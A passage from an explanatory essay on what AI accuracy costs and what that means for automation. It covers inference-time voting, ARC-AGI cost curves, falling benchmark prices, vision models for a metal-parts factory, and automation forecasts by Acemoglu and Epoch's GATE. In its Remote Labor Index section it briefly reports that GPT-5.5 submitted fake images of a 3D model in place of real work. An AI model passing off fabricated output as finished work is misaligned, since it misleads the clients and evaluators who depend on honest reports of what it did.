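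The savings depend on splitting the task into small steps. By the paper's formula, asking for 1,000 moves per call would nearly double the cost, and asking for 10,000 would multiply it by about 15,000, because two sequences that long would rarely both be free of mistakes.

Here too, the main danger was that separate runs would make the same mistake. The researchers noticed that when the model's reasoning went wrong, its answers tended to be very long or badly formatted, so the software discarded those answers and asked again. In a trial of 10,000 moves, each run twice, no move was wrong both times. In the full puzzle, one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

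The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers knew in advance how to divide it into steps, and they gave the model the strategy. The position of the disks provides all the information needed for the next call. Each move has one right answer, and software can check whether answers match exactly. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a language model could carry out instructions reliably.

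The truck driver's vehicle check has much of the same structure, with 20 separate yes-or-no items, although glare in a photograph could make every vote on an item wrong. Writing a market report has almost none of this structure. Nobody can list the steps beforehand, two good paragraphs rarely match word for word, and misreading the market on the first page affects every later page. The researchers suggest using a language model to judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing, but that model can also make mistakes.

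### What longer reasoning has cost

The best public record of accuracy against cost per task comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports results for an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model at two levels of spending. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per task, at $26 a task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at $4,560 a task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task.

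Roughly halving the error rate took about 172 times as much compute, nearly as large an increase as has historically been needed in training image classifiers. Each tenfold increase in compute raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The dollar amounts are rough because the model had no public price. Ord (2025) noticed that ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the cheaper setting from $20 to $200 a task, and ARC Prize later lowered it to $26.

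*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* says Ord generally sees returns to spending on inference as logarithmic, so each further gain requires multiplying the spending. It adds that this may matter less if there are thresholds, for example if a $100,000 query can solve a research problem that a $100 query can't. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also says scores typically level off as the same model reasons for longer.

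Newer models show the same pattern, but at prices so low that it may not matter. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives results for a Chinese model released in July 2026. On the first ARC-AGI test, the model scored 89.0% at 2 cents a task, slightly better than o3 did for thousands of dollars. On the harder second version, it scored 46.0% at low reasoning effort, 56.0% at high and 61.4% at maximum, where a task cost 4 cents. Even if moving from high to maximum effort added the full 4 cents, it would be worth doing whenever a mistake costs more than 74 cents.

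More reasoning sometimes lowers the cost. In ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the ARC-AGI test, the system plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores and costs for the whole test in September 2026 under two setups. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

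| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At higher effort, GPT-6 Astra finished the games in fewer moves, so it needed fewer calls and fewer tokens in total. Preserving its reasoning improved the score much more than any increase in effort, and cost less. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the model's launch, so the exact figures call for some caution. OpenAI had already described the same effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%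 in the standard setup and 100% with its reasoning preserved. A firm that wants fewer mistakes on a long task should therefore improve the software around the model before paying for more votes.

The right software matters for small models too. The winner of the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% at $0.20 a task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal gives the 2026 winner's score as 91.25% but doesn't give a cost. Many of the 2025 entries used refinement loops, in which a system proposes an answer, tests it and revises it. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) says this works only if the model knows enough about the subject and gets feedback that software can verify.

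### Who can afford it?

If the best results depend on ever more computing per task, they could become too expensive to use. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that forecasters extrapolate the length of the tasks agents can do without asking what the work costs. Ord's summary in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* suggests that the dollar cost "may be growing even faster" than the length of the tasks. Critics reply that the cost should be compared with a person's. By that measure, an agent that does a $1,000 job for $100 is as good a bargain as one that does a $100 job for $10. The critics find that the ratio of an agent's cost to a person's has not risen for the best models.

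Ord also argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, helps mainly by teaching the model to make good use of longer reasoning. If so, customers would pay for the gain again with every answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. It also argues that the data on reinforcement learning are limited.

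Charging by the answer also changes which users get the most accurate systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord predicted unequal access as providers introduce more expensive tiers. Whether the extra accuracy is worth buying depends on how many answers a firm needs and how damaging a wrong one would be. A clinic with 1,000 difficult scans a year could spend $5 on computing for each scan. The total would be $5,000, far less than it would need to train its own system. At $5 per decision, the metal-parts factory would spend $50 million a year, over a hundred times what it pays its inspectors.

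## What makes a given accuracy cheaper over time?

A firm that pays more today for fewer mistakes moves along a curve relating cost to accuracy. If the same accuracy costs less next year, the whole curve has fallen. Both can happen with the same system, but they affect the firm differently.

Suppose a camera system with 2% error costs the metal-parts factory $1,000 and one with 1% error costs $320,000, the 320-fold increase given by the formula from past projects. If every price on the curve fell 13-fold in a year, the two systems would cost about $77 and $24,600. The better one would still cost 320 times as much, so the curve would be as steep as before. But the factory weighs the system's price against the wages it would save. If 1% error would let the factory do without its remaining inspectors, who cost $83,000 a year, the better system would pay for itself in under four months instead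 of almost four years.

### How fast prices have fallen

The factor of 13 comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article by the research group Epoch AI. They tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a set benchmark score at each date. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023.

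The time a falling price needs to offset a 320-fold step is:

years = ln(320) / ln(yearly fall in price)

At 13-fold a year, that would take 2.2 years. The MIT models assume that a dollar buys 22% more computing each year, and at that rate it would take 29 years.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given accuracy fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens a model used on the whole test. The token count matters because a reasoning model can cost less per token and still cost more per answer.

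| What fell in price | Yearly fall | Years to offset a 320-fold step |
|---|---|---|
| A given benchmark score, Roodman and Bye's average | 13-fold | 2.2 |
| A score that models first reached two years ago, Roodman and Bye | 4.7-fold | 3.7 |
| A given benchmark score, Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| The same, from better methods alone | 3-fold | 5.3 |
| The lowest scores on GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues | 1.7-fold | 11 |
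| Computing, in the MIT models | 1.22-fold | 29 |

The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye put the initial rate at 75-fold a year, perhaps because a developer can charge a premium until competitors catch up. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold. If this difference persisted, the cost curve would flatten as well as fall. But it may flatten only for a while, because the highest scores are also the newest, and their prices may fall more slowly as they age.

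These figures are prices, which can differ from costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that AI companies use investors' money to charge customers less than the service costs to provide. Gundlach and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep the price of running them close to the cost of the chips.

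Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose even as the price of a given score fell, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Developers and their customers used the savings to buy higher scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, the data were too thin to show whether the price of a given score had fallen at all.

### Better methods and smaller models

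Gundlach and colleagues estimated the contribution of better methods by dividing the price trend for open-weight models by the fall in hardware prices. The remainder, about 3-fold a year, also includes anything else that made open models cheaper to run.

A small training run may gain much less from new methods than a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little, or even do harm, until a developer uses a lot of compute. In an invented example, one design multiplies the efficiency of a modest run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. The factory, which fine-tunes on a few thousand photographs, would then benefit mainly by starting from a pre-trained model whose developer used the new methods.

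Developers can also cut the cost of running a model by distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this as one reason why high scores became cheap so quickly. They also suggest the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but they don't estimate how much either contributed. In a 2025 comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less.

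The factory could use distillation too. At 0.15 cents an answer, a general model could label 40,000 photographs for $60, compared with about $1,700 for one inspector's verdict on each. The factory could then train a small classifier on those labels and run it on its own computer. The classifier can average out the general model's random errors, but it will learn any mistake the model makes consistently, such as taking a shallow pit for dust. Inspectors would still have to label the test photographs so that the factory could detect such mistakes.

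### Choosing examples instead of adding more

The learning curves described earlier assume that a firm adds examples at random. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues examined data pruning, or discarding the less useful examples. They worked out the theory for a perceptron, a very simple classifier, then tested it on neural networks.

According to the theory, keeping only the hardest examples helps when the original collection is large but hurts when it is small. Discarding the same share at every size leaves the exponent of the power law unchanged, so halving the error still requires increasing the data by the same factor as before. For error to fall faster than a power law, a firm has to discard a larger share as its collection grows. Sorscher and colleagues observed this faster decline in their experiments, including when they fine-tuned a pre-trained model.

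The factory is well placed to do this because its camera takes 10 million photographs a year at almost no cost. This saves money only if the factory can pick out the hard photographs before paying for labels, for example by sending inspectors the ones its current system classifies with the least confidence. The factory shouldn't start this way, though, because with only a few hundred labels, a system trained only on borderline scratches may never learn what an ordinary scratch looks like.

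The mix of examples also mattered in Lagasse and colleagues' 2025 language-model experiments, but their formula can't predict the best mix, so a firm has to find it by testing.

### Skipping the training

A pre-trained model that works without fine-tuning removes the cost of training data. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (Al-Hamadani, 2025) compared a trained object detector, YOLOv8m, with two vision-language models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4, which search an image for whatever object a written request names. An answer counted as correct if the box the model drew overlapped the true one sufficiently.

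| | YOLOv8m | Gemini Flash 2.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 5,000 images of everyday objects | 91.2% | 68.5% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy on rare specialist equipment | 0% (no training on it) | 30% | 32% |
| Cost before the first image | $11,616 | None | None |
| Cost per image | $0.00004 | $0.00025 | $0.01 |

Most of the initial cost is labelling. For 100 kinds of object, Al-Hamadani assumes 100 images each, three boxes per image, 30 cents per box and 20% for quality control and fees, or $10,800. The trained detector then has to save enough on each image to recover the initial cost:

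break-even volume = 11,616 / (0.00025 − 0.00004) = about 55 million images

That is about 150,000 images a day for a year. Compared with GPT-4, which cost 40 times as much as Gemini, the detector breaks even after about 1.2 million images.

The paper's figures undermine this result. The 91.2% comes from a detector trained on about 860,000 labelled boxes, but the $10,800 covers only 30,000. At the same price per box, labelling all of them would cost about $310,000 and raise the break-even volume to about 1.5 billion images. The experiment does not show how accurate a detector trained on only 30,000 boxes would be. The paper's projected totals also imply a higher running cost for the detector than the break-even formula uses. At 200 million images, those totals are $82,832 for the detector and $50,000 for Gemini, so the detector would never become cheaper than Gemini.

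The break-even volume also leaves out the value of the extra accuracy. Over a million images, the trained detector would cost about $11,400 more than Gemini and make 227,000 fewer mistakes, if it reached 91.2% accuracy. Training would pay for itself at that volume if each mistake cost more than 5 cents. A firm that looked only at the 55 million figure could wrongly choose the less accurate system.

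The result for rare equipment is more relevant to the factory, because its own castings probably have no images online. The vision-language models found about 80% of consumer products that are common online, such as wireless earbuds, but less than a third of equipment with fewer than 500 images online. But YOLOv8m scored zero on that equipment only because nobody had trained it on it, and the factory could train it on its own parts.

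Falling prices favour the untrained model. Al-Hamadani reports that labelling has cost between 10 and 50 cents a box for about a decade, while the price of a Gemini answer fell 80% in a year. The reported start date, October 2023, must be wrong, because Google hadn't yet released Gemini. If the price fell another 80%, to $0.00005 an image, the break-even volume from the formula would exceed a billion images, and below $0.00004 there would be no break-even volume.

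### A cheap system for catching shoplifters

A firm can lower the price further by calling the expensive model only when needed. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (Yagersew, 2026) describes Paza, a system for detecting shoplifting that needs no training on examples of theft. Small ready-made models follow each customer on the shop's cameras. If someone lingers for at least three seconds and does something suspicious, such as moving a hand towards the body, the software sends five frames to a vision-language model to check whether the person hid anything. Four cameras produce about 2,400 frames a minute, but the software makes at most 10 such requests a minute.

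Yagersew, who works for the company behind Paza, estimates that Paza costs $50 to $100 a month per shop, compared with $200 to $500 for a leading commercial rival that trains its own model. The comparison covers price and features but not how often the rival catches thieves, so a shop can't tell whether Paza would give it the same accuracy for less money.

The only accuracy test had a vision-language model judge 169 staged clips without the rest of the system. It caught 51 of 86 thefts and raised 6 false alarms on 83 innocent clips, so 89.5% of its alarms were right. Yagersew blames the missed thefts on the use of evenly spaced frames, which could miss the moment when the actor hid the item. In a real shop, the software would pick frames around that moment, which might reduce the number of missed thefts.

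Half the clips showed a theft, though, and very few customers steal. If one in 100 people the software checks is a thief, and the error rates stay the same, only about 8% of the alarms will be right, so staff would have to check about 13 alarms to find one theft. The system may still be useful to a small shop that couldn't afford any other, but the monthly price doesn't include the time staff spend checking those alarms.

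### The acceleration of 2026

General models have recently improved much faster than before. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This is a model's cross-entropy loss after its initial training on broad data, measured here on OpenAI code held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted a trend to the published figures, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gives to the next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

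A loss curve alone can't show whether accuracy has become cheaper, because OpenAI could have lowered its loss either with better methods, which make a given accuracy cheaper, or by spending more on training, which buys higher accuracy without making a given level cheaper. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, the user gw (2026) thinks both happened. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing power at once. If so, the fast rate of improvement may not last. But gw presents this as the leading explanation, not as an established fact.

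The measurement may also be imperfect. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI held back only a small amount of code for the test, and that Ord suspects the bend in the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that the measure doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Mowshowitz sees little change in pretraining over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and attributes nearly all the progress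 to later training and longer reasoning.

Some benchmark scores have risen even faster. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The error rate therefore fell about 40-fold in 14 months, though the revision means the two scores aren't exactly comparable.

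The price of a given FrontierMath score fell less steadily. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast...* (2026) reports that it changed little from 2025 into 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A firm that budgets for a steady 13-fold fall could wait a year and see little change in price, or pay for training just before the price drops.

AI doesn't improve equally fast at every task. Progress on three of the four capability measures that Epoch AI examined sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Progress on the fourth, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, continued at a steady rate. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers may not have trained for. Inspecting castings could be similar, since few developers have a reason to train a general model for it.

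### Costs that fall more slowly

In the 2024 model, a system with 97% accuracy costs the factory $3.5 million over five years. Engineers are the largest expense, and data accounts for $650,000. If data became 13 times cheaper, the total would fall only to about $2.9 million, and the minimum viable scale would drop from 19 million parts a year to about 16 million, still more than the factory makes. At 98% accuracy, where data makes up most of the cost, the same price drop would cut the total from $22 million to about $4.4 million. Cheaper data therefore helps most when the required accuracy is very high, and hardly at all when engineering costs already rule out a system.

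Data about the factory's own parts is unlikely to become 13 times cheaper in a year. A developer who improves a general model can offer the improvement to every customer. But only the factory can photograph its castings, and its inspectors have to decide which scratches matter to its customers. Their wages don't fall when chips get cheaper. The problem is worse in medicine, where Al-Hamadani puts the price of a specialist's labels at $1 or more per box.

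The factory also has to install the camera, steady the lighting, connect the software to the machine that removes bad parts, and then test whether the system meets the standard. Testing a cheaper model takes as many photographs as testing an expensive one with the same accuracy. The factory has to test again when it switches to a newer model to get a lower price.

### A cheaper score or a good enough system?

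The price of a given benchmark score can fall sharply without changing the price of a system accurate enough for a firm to use. A model that scores 75% on GPQA Diamond still gets one question in four wrong when its answers become 700 times cheaper. If no model reaches the accuracy a firm requires, the firm can't buy that accuracy as a ready-made service at any price.

Even the strongest models can fall short on real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two topped its general capability index.

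The price of an answer already matters little to the factory. It would spend $15,000 a year on verdicts, while the inspectors cost $417,000, and a 13-fold fall in price would save it less than $14,000 a year. A model accurate enough to replace the inspectors would be worth buying at today's price. The factory would still need inspectors if it used a less accurate model, even a free one.

Falling prices change the best time to buy. In the earlier example, cutting error from 2% to 1% would save $83,000 a year in wages. With a data exponent of 0.5, the extra photographs cost $48,000. If the same improvement became 13 times cheaper in a year, waiting would save about $44,000 on photographs but forgo $83,000 in wage savings, so the factory should buy now. With an exponent of 0.25, the photographs cost $3.8 million. Waiting a year would then save $3.5 million and forgo the same $83,000, so the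 factory should keep its inspectors until the price has fallen.

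## How much do forecasts of automation depend on rising accuracy costs?

To forecast AI's effect on a whole economy, an economist has to estimate how much of the work AI could do will be worth automating. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu of MIT started from an estimate, based on research into language models, that about 20% of US work is exposed to AI. He then assumed that firms would automate 23% of that work, a figure from the 2024 vision study by Svanberg and colleagues. It was the share of pay for vision tasks that they had found worth automating within single firms.

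### The multiplication behind the forecast

The essay *contra acemoglu on ai*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Acemoglu's elaborate model comes down to a simple formula:

productivity gain = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

The first factor is 20% × 23%, or 4.6%. Acemoglu used about 14.4% for the second, because experiments with AI assistants had suggested a 27% saving on labour, and labour makes up a little over half the cost of the work. Multiplying the two factors gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu then lowered this to about 0.5%, because the experiments had mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports the result as roughly 0.05% a year, with GDP rising by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

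The table repeats the 0.66% calculation with other estimates of the share worth automating, keeping the other two numbers fixed.

| Which exposed tasks firms automate | Share | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Worth automating in single firms, Li and colleagues | 10.8% | 0.31% |
| Worth automating in single firms, Svanberg and colleagues | 23% | 0.66% |
| Same, with free data and computing and a small engineering team | 49% | 1.4% |
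| One system per task for the whole economy, Svanberg and colleagues | 88% | 2.5% |
| One system per industry group, Li and colleagues | 96.7% | 2.8% |
| All of them | 100% | 2.9% |

The forecast varies ninefold, depending mostly on how many firms share a system. If accuracy were free and engineering much cheaper, but each system still served a single firm, Acemoglu's figure would only about double. Even if firms automated every exposed task, productivity would rise by less than 0.3% a year. Anyone who expects much more from AI has to dispute the 20% or the 14.4%. For example, Svanberg and colleagues cite an estimate that language models could at least partly automate about half of all tasks. If firms automated all of those, the gain would be 7.2%.

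The 23% estimate may be too low for language tasks. Svanberg and colleagues expect their reasoning to apply to these tasks too, but they note that language models adapt to new contexts better than vision models do. Firms also already have many emails and customer chats, so training data should cost less. Svanberg and colleagues leave open how many language tasks need no fine-tuning.

MIT's article describes the 23% as the share that firms could profitably automate within ten years, but Svanberg and colleagues calculated it using prices at the time of their study. Using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI systems will get no cheaper relative to wages.

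The two factors aren't fully compatible either, because the 23% counts tasks that a system takes over completely, while the 27% labour saving comes from people who kept doing the work with an AI's help. A higher share would also change the average saving. Tasks that had only just become worth automating would save firms almost nothing and lower the average, but cheaper systems would raise it by saving more on tasks that firms had already automated.

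*contra acemoglu on ai* makes the broader objection that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole economic impact but leaves out the most important channels before the calculation starts. If that is right, a better estimate of accuracy costs would correct only part of the forecast.

### Simulations to 2042

Svanberg and colleagues took the 2022 costs of computer vision systems, cut them all by the same percentage each year and recalculated which vision tasks would be worth automating within single firms. If costs halve every year, tasks accounting for half of vision-task pay become worth automating by 2026, though some tasks are still cheaper to leave to people in 2042. If costs fall by 10% a year, the tasks worth automating still account for less than half of that pay in 2042.

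Twenty years of 10% cuts make a system about 8 times cheaper, and four halvings make it 16 times cheaper, so these two results imply that the share reaches half somewhere in that range. If costs fell 20% a year, the middle path in the simulation, that would happen in the early to mid-2030s. A share of one half would more than double Acemoglu's estimate, to 1.4%.

The fastest path is hard to reconcile with the work a vision system requires. At a sixteenth of the 2022 cost, the metal-parts factory's 95% accurate system would cost about $180,000 over five years instead of $2.9 million. Even the "bare-bones" system, with free data and a small engineering team, costs $720,000. Systems could become that cheap only if AI also took over much of the engineering. The 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a given benchmark score doesn't help much, because it applies to the price of getting answers from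 a model. Svanberg and colleagues expect the slowest-falling cost to determine how quickly systems get cheaper.

In a second simulation, costs stay the same and shared services grow. A firm that builds a system can sell it to others, so the amount of work the system covers rises by 5%, 10% or 20% a year until it serves the whole market. Svanberg and colleagues assume that competition law makes large firms sell to small ones before their biggest rivals. Growth of 20% a year leads to significant automation within a decade, while growth of 5% takes decades to reach its full effect. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that growth will be fast, partly because sellers of business software may close as few as one deal in five. They therefore expect falling costs to spread computer vision more than shared services will.

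The required accuracy greatly affects how long automation would take to become viable, whether costs fell or a shared system grew from the factory's own volume. The factory's 10 million parts a year are below the minimum viable scale, which is 15 million for 95% accuracy, 19 million for 97% and 117 million for 98%. The table shows how long it would take to close each gap in either case.

| Required accuracy | Costs fall 50% a year | Costs fall 20% a year | Costs fall 10% a year | Shared system grows 20% a year | Shared system grows 5% a year |
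|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7 months | 1.8 years | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 8 years |
| 97% | 11 months | 2.9 years | 6 years | 3.5 years | 13 years |
| 98% | 3.5 years | 11 years | 23 years | 13 years | 50 years |

If costs fall by 20% a year, raising accuracy from 95% to 97% adds about a year to the wait for automation, and reaching 98% adds another eight. If data costs rise more slowly with accuracy than the steep data formula implies, the 98% system could arrive almost as soon as the 95% one.

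Svanberg and colleagues conclude that automation would be gradual. In their simulation, if costs halve every year and firms automate each task as soon as doing so is profitable, automation eliminates 6% to 8% of vision-task pay a year at its peak. They compare this with the 11% of US private-sector jobs that employers eliminated each year between 2017 and 2019, while total employment grew. But vision tasks account for only 1.6% of all pay, so 8% of that is about 0.13%. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how disruptive AI would be if it automated language work at the same speed.

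### What adoption surveys can test

The simulations estimate the share of work that would be worth automating, which can be well above the share that firms have automated. Official surveys mostly count the firms that use AI. In the US Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey, fewer than 6% of firms used any AI-related technology, a figure that Brookings cites as evidence for the model. Those firms accounted for 18% of employment, so they were larger than average. This fits the idea that a system needs a minimum scale, although large firms tend to adopt most new technologies first.

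There can be a lot of automation even if few firms use AI, since fewer than one firm in 10,000 accounts for all the automation in the model of Li and colleagues. Widespread use wouldn't be strong evidence of automation either, because a shop that uses a chatbot to draft emails counts the same as a factory that has replaced its inspectors. The Census Bureau's newer Business Trends and Outlook Survey also includes questions about AI use. To tell whether 2026 is closer to the fast path or the slow one, a survey would have to measure how many hours people still spend on particular tasks.

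### Models with a compute threshold

Some forecasts leave out the cost of accuracy altogether. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the whole economy in which AI can do a task once developers have enough effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better chips and better methods. Between a starting level and the level needed for full automation, the share of tasks that AI can do is:

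share = f + (1 − f) × log(C / C_start) / log(C_full / C_start)

C is the effective compute behind the best AI system, and f is the share of tasks already automated at the start. Suppose f is 10% and full automation takes 10,000 times the starting compute. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds 22.5 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, so the share reaches 55% after a hundredfold increase. The paper cites earlier models by Davidson (2023) and by Korinek and Suh (2024) that also tie automation to compute.

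In GATE, harder tasks can cost more to automate. If a task needs somewhat more compute than the largest training run provided, AI can still do it by using more compute each time, up to a limit. But AI either can or cannot do a given task, and once it can, AI systems, which the paper calls "digital workers", can replace people one for one. The model doesn't represent a camera that judges four fifths of the parts and leaves the rest to inspectors, or a hospital that requires fewer mistakes than a shop.

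GATE also has a single planner allocating resources for the whole world, so no firm is too small to automate. It leaves out the availability and quality of data, a limitation noted in the paper. In the MIT models, small firm size and expensive data are the main reasons people keep doing tasks themselves.

A user of a threshold model could account for accuracy by changing the threshold, C_full. Suppose the people who chose C_full assumed a 4% error rate, but employers require 1%. The error rate then has to halve twice. If each halving takes 16 times the compute, as in the fourth-power argument, C_full should be 256 times as high. If each takes about 500 times the compute, as the benchmark record suggested in 2020, C_full should be roughly 260,000 times as high. The choice of C_full therefore includes an assumption about accuracy, even though the number looks purely technical.

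In models like GATE, which treat tasks as complements, the tasks AI can't do limit the whole economy's output, so the last tasks to be automated matter most. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI labour is practically unlimited, and people move freely to the remaining tasks. The economy's effective labour is then 4 times its original level when AI can do half of all tasks, 100 times when it can do 90%, and 10,000 times when it can do 99%. In Acemoglu's formula, by contrast, going from 90% to 99% adds only a tenth to the gain. If the last tasks to be automated are those where mistakes are most costly, a wrong assumption about accuracy would barely change Acemoglu's forecast but could change GATE's greatly.

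### A test on whole projects

Forecasters can check these assumptions against how often AI does acceptable work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent got the same instructions and files, and three people decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

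In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Poor quality was the most common problem, affecting 46% of the AI submissions, while 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. However, newer models showed steady improvement when evaluators compared the agents with each other. The pass rate can stay low despite this progress until the work becomes good enough to pass, and may then rise quickly.

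That is roughly what happened.

| Date | Best system | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The two middle scores come from an update by the Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind the index, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

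Better models explain only part of the rise. By July, the software had a second AI agent that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, three times its competitors' limit. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $930, more than the $633 freelancers charged on average. At a 41.3% pass rate, the same spending would come to about $360 per accepted project.

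Those costs leave out the expense of checking whether the work is good. When the Center for AI Safety used AI judges, they overestimated GPT-5.5's pass rate almost threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model itself.

The index leaves out a lot of remote work, including projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. It also counts partial automation as failure. A project fails even if a freelancer could fix the agent's drawing in ten minutes, so the 59% that Fable 5.2 failed may include many projects where it would save most of the labour. A client who buys one drawing may also accept work that an employer would not want every day.

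Even so, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months counts against one argument in the 2024 study. Svanberg and colleagues gave two reasons why general models were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely. They expected progress in general models to slow as training costs rose, but it has not slowed on this index. They also expected developers to lack the necessary data, which still applies to much of the work in their study. For example, one manufacturer wanted a system to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. A developer of general models is unlikely to have enough pictures of those parts, even if its models get much better at freelance projects.
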